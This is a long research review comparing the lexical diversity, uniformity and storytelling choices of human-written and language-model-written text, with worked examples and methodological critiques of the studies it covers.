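In every model family, the larger model's text was harder to distinguish from human writing, though only slightly for Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B was the clear outlier, but accuracy for this model rose to between 84.24% (abstracts) and 95.68% (stories) when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each domain. Its texts therefore do differ from human ones, but in ways that vary by genre.

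To see which features mattered, Shan and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time, retrained the classifier and recorded how much accuracy fell. They did this for all the texts together, for each domain and for each model, making 14 conditions. The type-token ratio was among the five most important features in all but one condition, GPT-OSS-120B, for which burstiness mattered most. Entropy was among the top five in 12 conditions.

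They also ran a smaller test on two proprietary models, with accuracy of 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. The lower accuracy may be due more to the test than to newer models writing more like people. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 97.78% in the main study but only about 80% in the researchers' temperature test, which used a smaller set of texts.

### Editing leaves a different trace

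Many people write their own drafts and use a model to revise them. Shan and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B edit 1,000 of the human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to paraphrasing. They set aside 20 of the originals to train classifiers, which left 273,420 edited texts to analyze.

Editing slightly raised the type-token ratio (paired d of 0.24) and lowered entropy (−0.28), whereas texts that models wrote themselves were higher on both. Length probably explains part of this. Requests for concision shortened the texts, raised the type-token ratio (0.80) and lowered entropy (−0.61). Requests for more detail lengthened them and raised entropy (0.47), but hardly changed the type-token ratio (0.07).

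Shan and colleagues report that the main effect of editing is a fall in lexical density (d = −3.10), but this is inconsistent with their own breakdown. Across the eight categories of editing, d for lexical density ranges from −0.01 to 0.45, which can't produce a large overall fall. One set of figures must be wrong, so the density result is unreliable until they correct the error.

Even without that figure, other results support the finding that edited text stays close to the human original. A classifier using the 14 features distinguished edited text from fully model-written text with 93.2% accuracy, but edited text from human text with only 69.8%. When classifying all three types, it labeled 31.9% of edited texts as human and 5.5% as model-written.

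When a model edits a person's text, the type-token ratio may stay much the same, but the choice of words still changes. "Notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times, while "hence" was about a sixth as frequent. EditLens, a neural network that takes the text itself as input rather than the 14 features, distinguished edited from human text with 93.1% accuracy.

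### Length and the choice of measure

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and gave it 30 times to each of four OpenAI models. They used a moving-average type-token ratio, which corrects for length by calculating the ratio for every run of 50 consecutive words and averaging the results.

In the table, the first two columns and the last come from the study's averages. The plain ratio is the second column divided by the first. "Walk" and "walked" count as the same word.

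| Writer | Words | Distinct words | Plain ratio | Distinct words per 50-word window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

GPT-3.5 has a slightly narrower vocabulary than people by the plain ratio of distinct words to total words, but a clearly wider one by the measure that corrects for length. Its plain ratio is lower only because its essays are much longer. Length may also explain some of the early reports of narrow vocabulary, since GPT-3.5 was the usual model in 2023 and often wrote at length.

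The ratios in the table also differ between model generations. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini have higher ratios than people by both measures, even though their essays are longer. GPT-4's plain ratio is about the same as the human one, which fits the nearly equal averages that Rallapalli and colleagues found for people and models up to GPT-4.

One essay question is a narrow test, and the participants received a flat fee, so some may have hurried. Roongta and colleagues found a difference in the same direction across more kinds of writing, using another corrected measure, MTLD. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines MTLD as the average number of tokens before the type-token ratio drops below a set threshold. All 18 models scored above the human texts in all four types of writing. The email comparison is the fairest because the lengths were similar. Human emails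 averaged 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). However, the human emails were not written in response to the same prompts, and many came from Enron employees writing quickly at work.

### Varied texts in a repetitive collection

The type-token ratio of one text does not measure anything about the next text. In this invented example, each source wrote three eight-word texts.

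| Model | Person |
|---|---|
| A quiet testament to patience, craft and memory. | The dog ate the cake and the candles. |
| A quiet testament to courage, hope and renewal. | My bus was late, so I was late. |
| A quiet testament to family, faith and home. | Rain again, rain tomorrow, then more rain Friday. |

The model never repeats a word within a text, while the person does so every time. The result changes when the three texts are counted together:

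| Measure | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words ÷ words, in each text | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Distinct words ÷ words, all three texts | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Distinct four-word sequences ÷ all such sequences | 13/15 = 0.87 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

This model would measure as more diverse than the person if a study averaged the ratios of individual texts, but less diverse if it pooled the texts, and both results would be correct.

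Massaro's study pools the texts and counts 122,758 distinct words in the 8 million human tokens, but only 46,260 in the 8 million model tokens. The next table gives the number of distinct sequences as a share of all sequences.

| Length of sequence | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 2 words | 0.165 | 0.255 |
| 3 words | 0.473 | 0.656 |
| 4 words | 0.688 | 0.887 |

People's misspellings and odd names could inflate the human figures. Massaro tested for this by removing every sequence that occurs only once, and the models still relied more heavily on their most frequent phrases. A more serious weakness is that the two collections weren't written in response to the same prompts. If several models answered the same question, they would share phrases for that reason alone.

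Massaro also compares a memoir that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography. In the ChatGPT memoir, 76% of four-word sequences are distinct, compared with 99% in the Adams excerpt. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in about 31,000 tokens, while Adams's most frequent three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22 times. But Adams was an unusually careful stylist, and a person assembled the ChatGPT book from prompted output, so it may resemble a collection more than a single text.

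Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more closely matched texts in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* They had Llama 3 8B rewrite eight collections of human documents, and also compared ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to the same questions. The model-written documents had higher type-token ratios on average. Shorter length doesn't fully explain this, because in some collections the rewrites were slightly longer than the originals.

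Huang and colleagues then pooled the texts in each collection and ranked the words from most to least frequent. On logarithmic scales, frequency falls with rank in a roughly straight line, and a steeper line means that the writer relies more on the highest-ranked words. Among the 2,000 most frequent words, the model's line was flatter than the human one in eight of nine collections, so the model spread its use more evenly over common words. Among rarer words its line was steeper in all nine, so it drew on a narrower range of them. In a set of online forum answers, for example, the slope for common words was 1.06 in the human text and 0.95 in Llama 3's, while the slope for rare words was 1.65 in the human text and 1.85 in Llama 3's. Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern for rare words in the three collections tested, and temperature made little difference.

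*LaMini-LM* (2023) reports that instructions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo were less diverse than human ones on the moving-average ratio. Pooling may also explain this early result, which length correction should have prevented. Instructions are short, so if the researchers ran the 50-word window over the whole set, each window would have covered several instructions and picked up phrases repeated across them.

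### Genre, tuning and human repetition

The results for news are the hardest to reconcile with the view that newer models have wider vocabularies. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) extended Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of *New York Times* openings to tuned models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The base models of 2023 had been more lexically diverse than the journalists, but the tuned models were less diverse than both the journalists and the base models.

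However, Gude and colleagues counted lexical types, which are detailed grammatical classes such as verbs that need two complements, rather than distinct words. A writer who replaces "important" with "significant" and then "crucial" adds words but perhaps no new types. Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models avoid names, dates and measurements, which journalists use constantly. Only the tuned models received instructions to write as a professional journalist, so the study can't show that tuning alone caused the drop.

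*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) isolates tuning better, since it compares base and tuned versions of the same models. The tuned versions had higher lexical diversity but lower diversity of syntax and meaning. In the one model family the researchers followed through each stage, training on example responses changed little, and the increase came with training on preferred and rejected responses. This fits the higher scores of recent chat models. It also means that "less diverse" can be true of a tuned model's sentences while "more diverse" is true of its words. (Shan and colleagues describe all eight of their models as tuned, but the two Qwen versions they list are base models, so their results can't be entirely due to tuning.)

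Some recent models differ little from people in lexical diversity. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measures it with a moving average over 100 words, and several Anthropic models scored close to human texts at temperatures of both 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues base the remaining explanation on the principle of least effort, which holds that speakers reuse familiar words to save themselves trouble, while listeners benefit from more specific ones. In their data, Llama 3 used more synonyms for the same idea than people did, and it often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". They attribute this to training on human ratings, but they did not test that directly.

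Human repetition is not a sign of a poor vocabulary. In Kendro and colleagues' study, participants with doctorates scored no higher on lexical diversity than those who had finished only high school, and native speakers scored no higher than non-native ones. A classifier using four diversity measures guessed a participant's level of education correctly 25.9% of the time, where chance was 25%. The same measures distinguished human writing from model writing with 97.2% accuracy, although the test set had only 72 essays.

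## Uniformity: how alike texts are, and compared with what

People who complain that model texts are all alike may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Texts to compare | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats itself | One model's answers to the same prompt | Mean cosine similarity over all pairs |
| Models resemble each other | Different models' answers to the same prompt | Mean cosine similarity over pairs from different models |
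| Model texts vary less across topics | Texts written for many prompts | Standard deviation of a feature |
| Sentences within a text vary less | Sentences of the same text | Mean cosine similarity between sentences, or standard deviation of their lengths |

A model can repeat itself on a single request, giving every user nearly the same poem about autumn, even if its poems, recipes and news reports have little in common. Another model might never write the same poem twice but use the same sentence rhythm in every text. To establish uniformity with any of the four measures, researchers must make the same measurement on comparable human texts.

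### Averaging over pairs of texts

To find out how much a model repeats itself, researchers usually collect n answers to one prompt, compute an embedding for each, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here zᵢ is the embedding of answer i, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Three answers make three pairs, so if their similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, S is 0.8. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. To compare two models, researchers average the similarities of pairs that contain one answer from each model. With 50 answers per model, there are 2,500 such pairs.

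Very different sets of texts can have the same average similarity. Suppose nine of ten answers compare time to a river and have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, while the tenth compares it to a thief and has a similarity of 0.5 with each of the others. The average is (36 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.82. Ten answers with ten different metaphors would have the same average if every pair had a similarity of 0.82.

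### Variation within and between authors

Texts by a group of people vary for two reasons: each person's own texts vary, and the people differ from one another. The law of total variance separates the two. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) For a feature X and an author A, it is:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | A)] + Var(E[X | A])

E[Var(X | A)] is the average variance within an author's texts, and Var(E[X | A]) is the variance of the authors' averages. In this invented example, three people each write three texts, and X is a text's average sentence length in words.

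| Author | Three texts | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Ben | 16, 20, 24 | 20 | 10.7 |
| Carla | 27, 28, 29 | 28 | 0.7 |

- **Within authors:** (2.7 + 10.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 4.7
- **Between authors:** the averages are 12, 20 and 28, with a variance of (64 + 0 + 64) / 3 = 42.7
- **Total:** 4.7 + 42.7 = 47.4, or 47.3 without rounding, which is also the variance of all nine texts taken together

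About 90% of the variation comes from differences between the authors. Suppose a model writes nine texts with averages of 15, 17, 18, 20, 20, 20, 22, 23 and 25 words. Their variance is 8.4, which is higher than Anna's or Carla's and lower than Ben's. It is 1.8 times the average variance within one person's texts, but less than a fifth of the variance across all three people's texts.

Researchers can also group texts by prompt instead of by author. The law then separates variation among answers to the same prompt from variation across topics.

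### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and resemble each other comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and tested more than 70 models on them. They report on 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen Max. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

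When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the mean pairwise similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a set of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced identical mottos.

Jiang and colleagues then tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less probable than the most probable one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

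To show that this was high, they paired answers to different requests at random, and all of these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The current version of the paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. The paper includes no answers written by people.

### How similar are two different ideas?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to different requests are too easy a comparison for judging how alike answers to the same request are, because two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. A better comparison would be pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief.

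The researchers built such pairs from the original data in two ways. For 15 requests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the answers and assigned each to one core idea. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the embeddings, and they took pairs from different clusters.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (Claude's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
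| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | not given | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. But pairs of answers to the same request exceed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of the effect is real.

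Their comparison has two weaknesses, which work in opposite directions. All the answers came from models, so if models share a style that makes even different ideas sound alike, the reference is too high and the comparison misses some uniformity. The reference also leaves out same-idea pairs, so any group whose members sometimes have the same idea will exceed it, including a group of people. The remaining effect therefore doesn't show that models are more alike than people are.

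Two studies disagree about the metaphors language models use for time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 metaphors in two dimensions and found two main regions, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. They also collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of those, though some answers listed several metaphors.

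The "two clusters" description was wrong, but the corrected picture is hardly more varied. Time was also an unusually favorable example for the original claim, since it was the least varied of 12 topics when the researchers compared each model's answers with one another. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. It seems unlikely that nine in ten people would choose that comparison, but neither study measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but abandoned them as a baseline because they suspected that most had come from language models.

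A newer model's answers are about as similar to each other as an older model's. Across the 12 topics, the mean similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805.

### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues could not restore variety with min-p sampling, which leaves open whether users can reduce repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p is a poor test, because the human ratings its inventors collected don't show that it increases diversity. They instead tried five rewordings of the prompt. One began by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

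All five rewordings raised the effective rank of the answers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 when all 15 models were pooled. Longer answers can't explain the increase, since the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

It is less clear that the reworded prompts produced a wider range of ideas. By Claude's labels, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers Claude could classify, but the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The researchers didn't check whether the reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors. Prompting changes the measured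 diversity substantially, but some of the gain may be in wording alone.

### A human baseline in 13 languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes the human answers that both earlier studies lacked. They come from OpenAssistant2, a collection in which volunteers wrote prompts and replied to them as if they were the assistant. The researchers took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies. 23 instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights, from the OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse families, answered every prompt 50 times.

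| Two answers to the same prompt by | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people, and answers from a single model were more alike still. For each of the 23 models, the model's own answers were significantly more alike than different people's answers.

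The comparison between one model's answers and different people's answers gave the same result with two other embedding models and with a measure that uses no embeddings. That measure, the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common, averaged 0.275 for two answers by one model and 0.133 for two answers by different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed these averages (0.268 and 0.130).

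Comparing different models with different people is fairer, but Davey and colleagues checked this comparison less thoroughly. They used only one embedding model and didn't correct for length. For five of the Qwen3 models, the text also included the reasoning written before the answer, which could make those models look more alike. Even so, 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models had a higher similarity than people did. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently outside English, and incoherent answers have little in common with other text.

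Basque, one of the three languages that the models translated into worst, was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. More generally, the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its own answers in that language were, compared with people's answers. This held after the researchers removed cases where a model often answered in the wrong language, so those cases alone don't explain it. The result is a correlation from one set of languages, ten of them European, but it suggests that better models won't automatically write more varied text.

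### One model against one person or many

The similarity of 0.857 comes from a comparison of one model with many people, which Davey and colleagues chose deliberately. They argue that readers normally encounter many human writers, but millions of users may consult the same model, so a model that varies less than a group of people can make what everyone reads more alike.

This is a good reason if the question is how models affect what the public reads, but it does not show that a model is more repetitive than a person. The law of total variance makes the difference precise, because for embeddings of length 1, one minus the mean pairwise similarity is a variance.

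| | Within one writer | Between writers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.250 |
| People | unknown | unknown | 0.343 |

The total variation among the models' answers is 0.250 (1 − 0.750), and the variation within one model is 0.143 (1 − 0.857). So 57% of the total is variation that a single model produces when asked the same thing again. For people, only the total (0.343) is known, because each volunteer answered a prompt once. If less than 42% of the human variation (0.143 / 0.343) lies within individuals, a typical person repeats themselves more than a typical model does. Asking someone the same question 50 times wouldn't easily settle this, because people remember their earlier answers.

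About three human answers per prompt are enough to estimate average similarity, since each pair is a fair sample of two people and there are 390 prompts to average over. But they are too few to show how often people choose the most popular idea for a given prompt. If 80% of people compared time to a river, the chance that all three answers would do so is about 51% (0.8³). If only 60% did, the chance would still be about 22%. Three answers therefore can't show whether the models' preference for rivers is unusual.

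Comparing many models with many people avoids the mismatch. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) did this with creativity tests and found that the models' responses varied much less than people's, even after allowing for similarities between models and for structural differences between model and human responses. This agrees with Davey and colleagues' comparison of 0.750 with 0.657, though creativity tests are a narrow kind of writing. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticizes the common practice of comparing a single model text with a single human one, which can't measure variation between writers.

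Someone who wants a model to imitate a particular person also needs to compare its texts with that person's own. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that journalists differed more from each other than from a model. So a model's texts can be too uniform to represent a newsroom and still vary too much, or in the wrong ways, to pass for one reporter's.

### Variation in countable features

Similar embeddings usually mean similar content, so the studies above provide little evidence about style. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, measured variation in ten features, including text length, sentence length, type-token ratio and the share of emotional words. They used the same RAID texts as Rallapalli and colleagues, so the newest model in their data is GPT-4.

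For each source, Zanotto and Aroyehun averaged every feature, measured how far each text was from that average point, and took the standard deviation of the distances. The standard deviation was higher for human texts than for model texts, both overall and across genres, and was similar among newer models. They interpret these results as a sign that model text is becoming homogeneous.

This measure is questionable, however. Suppose four texts have the values (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5) on two features. The texts differ, but each is 5 from the average point, so the standard deviation of the distances is zero, the same as for four identical texts. Two models with equal scores can also write very differently, because their average points can be far apart.

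Text length may also dominate the result, because lengths run to hundreds of words while a type-token ratio never exceeds 1, and the method description doesn't mention putting the features on a common scale. The spread of individual features is more informative. The paper reports standard errors, and multiplying these by the square root of the number of texts per source (13,371) gives the standard deviations below. The model figures are for sampling without a penalty on repeated words.

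| Source | Text length (words) | Average sentence length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 320 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | 111 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 77 | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 63 | 16.2 |

All four models varied much less than people in text length. In sentence length, GPT-4 varied less than a third as much as people, while Llama 2 varied about as much as people. On the type-token ratio, however, Rallapalli and colleagues found that human texts clustered more tightly. Uniformity therefore depends on both the feature and the model. *Like a Human?* (Bagdasarov and Alves, 2025) likewise found that human writers varied more in syntax but less in vocabulary than models.

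Zanotto and Aroyehun's second method, which used style embeddings, gave a different result. These embeddings are meant to place texts with a similar style close together whatever their topic. By this measure, chat models varied about as much as people did, and much more than base models did. The results for genre also differed between the two methods, with poetry among the most varied genres by countable features but less varied than other genres by style embeddings. The researchers don't know which stylistic properties the embeddings capture, so it is hard to say which method to trust.

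They attribute the greater variety of human text to individual style. That is plausible, but RAID doesn't identify its human authors, so nobody can use it to separate variation within each author's writing from variation between authors.

### Sentences within one text

Zanotto and Aroyehun also measured how similar the sentences within a text are to each other. The mean cosine similarity was 0.30 in human texts, 0.35 in GPT-4's and 0.37 to 0.38 in ChatGPT's. The chat models therefore stayed closer to one topic within a text, or restated it more often.

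Lower similarity isn't always better, because a text that drifts from one subject to another also has dissimilar sentences. With random sampling, the base versions of Mistral and MPT scored 0.28 and 0.27, below the human figure, and a penalty on repeated words lowered MPT's score to 0.22. GPT-2 scored 0.59 when it always chose the most probable token, because it fell into loops. Length could also affect the scores, since a longer text has more room to change the subject and the human texts were longer than those of the chat models.

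Sentence length is easier to interpret. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found that sentence lengths varied more in human news writing than in text by six models of that period, including LLaMA 65B and Falcon 7B. But lengths can vary across a collection because each article mixes long and short sentences, or because some articles use long sentences throughout and others use short ones. The total variance of sentence length is the sum of the variance within articles and the variance between them, and only the variance within articles is relevant to the complaint that model prose has a monotonous rhythm.

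### Rewriting human texts

When a model rewrites existing texts, the authors and topics stay the same, so any change in variety comes from the rewriting. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. They combined several features into one complexity score for each text, and report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50%.

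The table shows the change in variance for two of the instructions, calculated from the rounded variances in the paper.

| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct grammar and syntax | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Correct grammar and syntax | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
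| Llama 3 70B | Correct grammar and syntax | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and the fall was statistically significant in ten. The exception was Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. The significant 18% fall for Gemini Pro also lies slightly outside the reported range. These effects are moderate. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a 21% fall in variance reduces the typical distance from the average by 11%, and a 50% fall reduces it by 29%.

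Most of the variation among 1,000 separate texts is probably between writers, so Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides a writer's traits. They used other collections in which each writer's age, gender, politics or personality was known, and trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06. The score for age fell most, from 0.351 to 0.260, where guessing would score 0.244. The classifiers also labeled writers as older more often, and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, when the texts had been rewritten.

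This is some evidence that rewriting removes differences between people, but it probably overstates the loss. The classifiers were trained only on original texts. If a model makes every author's vocabulary more formal, such a classifier may mistake them all for older writers even though the differences between them survive. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the accuracy. Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting erased several known links between word use and personality, but some of these changes are tiny. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant, but it was already very weak in the original texts.

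## Uniformity in fiction and across years of writing

Writers make more choices in a short story than in an abstract or a news report, such as who the characters are, what happens to them and how much the narrator explains. So if models write more uniformly than people, the difference should be clear in fiction. Literary scholars already had a standard tool for comparing the style of stories, Burrows's Delta, which measures how differently two texts use common words.

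### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced the measure in 2002 to identify unknown authors. A word's z-score in a text is its rate there minus its average rate in the whole collection, divided by the standard deviation of its rate. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts' z-scores. For texts A and B and a set of n words, the formula that Rybicki gives amounts to:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|

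Here is an invented example with three words, using rates per 1,000 words.

| Word | Text A | Text B | Collection average | Standard deviation | z(A) | z(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 70 | 55 | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| and | 25 | 30 | 30 | 5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| but | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Delta is (1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 1.17. The gap of two uses of "but" counts as much as the gap of five uses of "and" because "but" varies less across the collection. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, point out that the collection averages cancel out, so for "the", (70 − 55) / 10 gives 1.5 directly. They also conclude that the method suits only texts of a single, well-defined type.

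In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2025) applied Delta to the 100 most frequent words in a set of short stories. Paid online workers wrote 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. Each story continued one of two openings, in which someone creates an artificial human and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the closest groups of stories.

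Stories by the same model clustered tightly, while human stories were more scattered. The models' clusters merged with each other before merging with the human stories. GPT-4's stories were more alike than GPT-3.5's. The overlaps were mostly GPT-3.5 stories that landed in or near human clusters. O'Sullivan calls these overlaps rare but judges this from diagrams and gives no count.

The human stories are more scattered partly because they come from many people, while each model is compared with them one at a time. Delta is also noisy for short texts. A word used 3 times per 1,000 words appears about once in a 300-word story, so one extra use doubles its rate. If the human stories varied more in length, that alone could make them more scattered.

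All three models are old, but text from current models is still recognizable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight developers, no model they tested named the right company more than 35% of the time. So models can resemble each other more than people do and still be easy to tell apart.

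### Comparing stories in threes

Two stories can use common words differently and still have the same plot. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared the plots of human and model stories. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, as well as three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI.

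Each comparison uses three stories written for the same prompt. One is the reference, and a judge decides which of the other two has a narrative more similar to it. This is easier than scoring a story for originality. For the largest test, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared embeddings of those parts. The program's choices matched the human judges' choices 82% of the time on 100 sets of three stories, and the human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

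Embeddings can be a poor guide to how varied stories are. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), cosine distance matched human ratings of variety less closely than another automated measure did. Thennal and Hatzel's method therefore gets important support from its agreement with human judges.

| Reference story by | Candidate chosen | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A person's story over a model's | 9.2% to 16.8% |
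| A model | The same model's other story over someone else's | 80% to 90% for most models |
| A person | Another person's story over a model's | 30.8% |

A judge choosing at random would score 50% in every row. The main exceptions in the second row are Kimi K2.5 (73.9%) and the OLMo version trained only on example responses (62.6%).

The 30.8% figure means that a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. For example, if two people's stories are at 0 and 10 on a line and a model's story is at 5, each person's story is 5 away from the model's but 10 away from the other person's. Zamaraeva and colleagues found the same pattern in journalists' grammar.

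The last two rows again compare one model with different people, but the models also resembled each other. When the reference was a model's story, the human judges chose a different model's story over a person's as more similar to it in 91.1% of 56 judgments. The human stories each had at least 100 upvotes, and if the forum's readers reward surprising plots, this selection exaggerates human variety.

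Thennal and Hatzel then tried to make the models' stories more varied. They showed each model all the earlier model stories for a prompt and asked for a story as different from those as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones. Among the OLMo 7B versions, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 noticeably increased variety only in the version trained just on example responses.

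### Plot, theme and moral ambiguity

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used much longer stories to examine which storytelling choices differ between people and models. They took 10,272 published stories, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a writing prompt from each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 write stories from the prompts. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. Its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample.

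| Storytelling choice | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices decide the ending | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |

People's stories also jumped around in time slightly more than models' did (2.40 against 2.12 on a five-point scale). The paper states that people break the fourth wall in 67% of stories and models in 39%, but its appendix lists these figures as averages on a scale (0.67 and 0.39), so they aren't percentages of stories.

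A classifier that used only questions about narrative, not style, distinguished human stories from model stories with an average F1 score of 0.93. When Gemini removed clichés and overwritten passages from 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 0.955 to 0.939.

Some of the difference in subplots may come from the setup. A short prompt is likely to convey a story's main premise but lose its side plots. Stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi also averaged about 3,000 words, against 6,400 for the human ones, which leaves less room for subplots. The classifier did equally well on human and model stories of similar length, so length doesn't explain the overall difference, but that test doesn't measure how much of the gap in subplots would remain.

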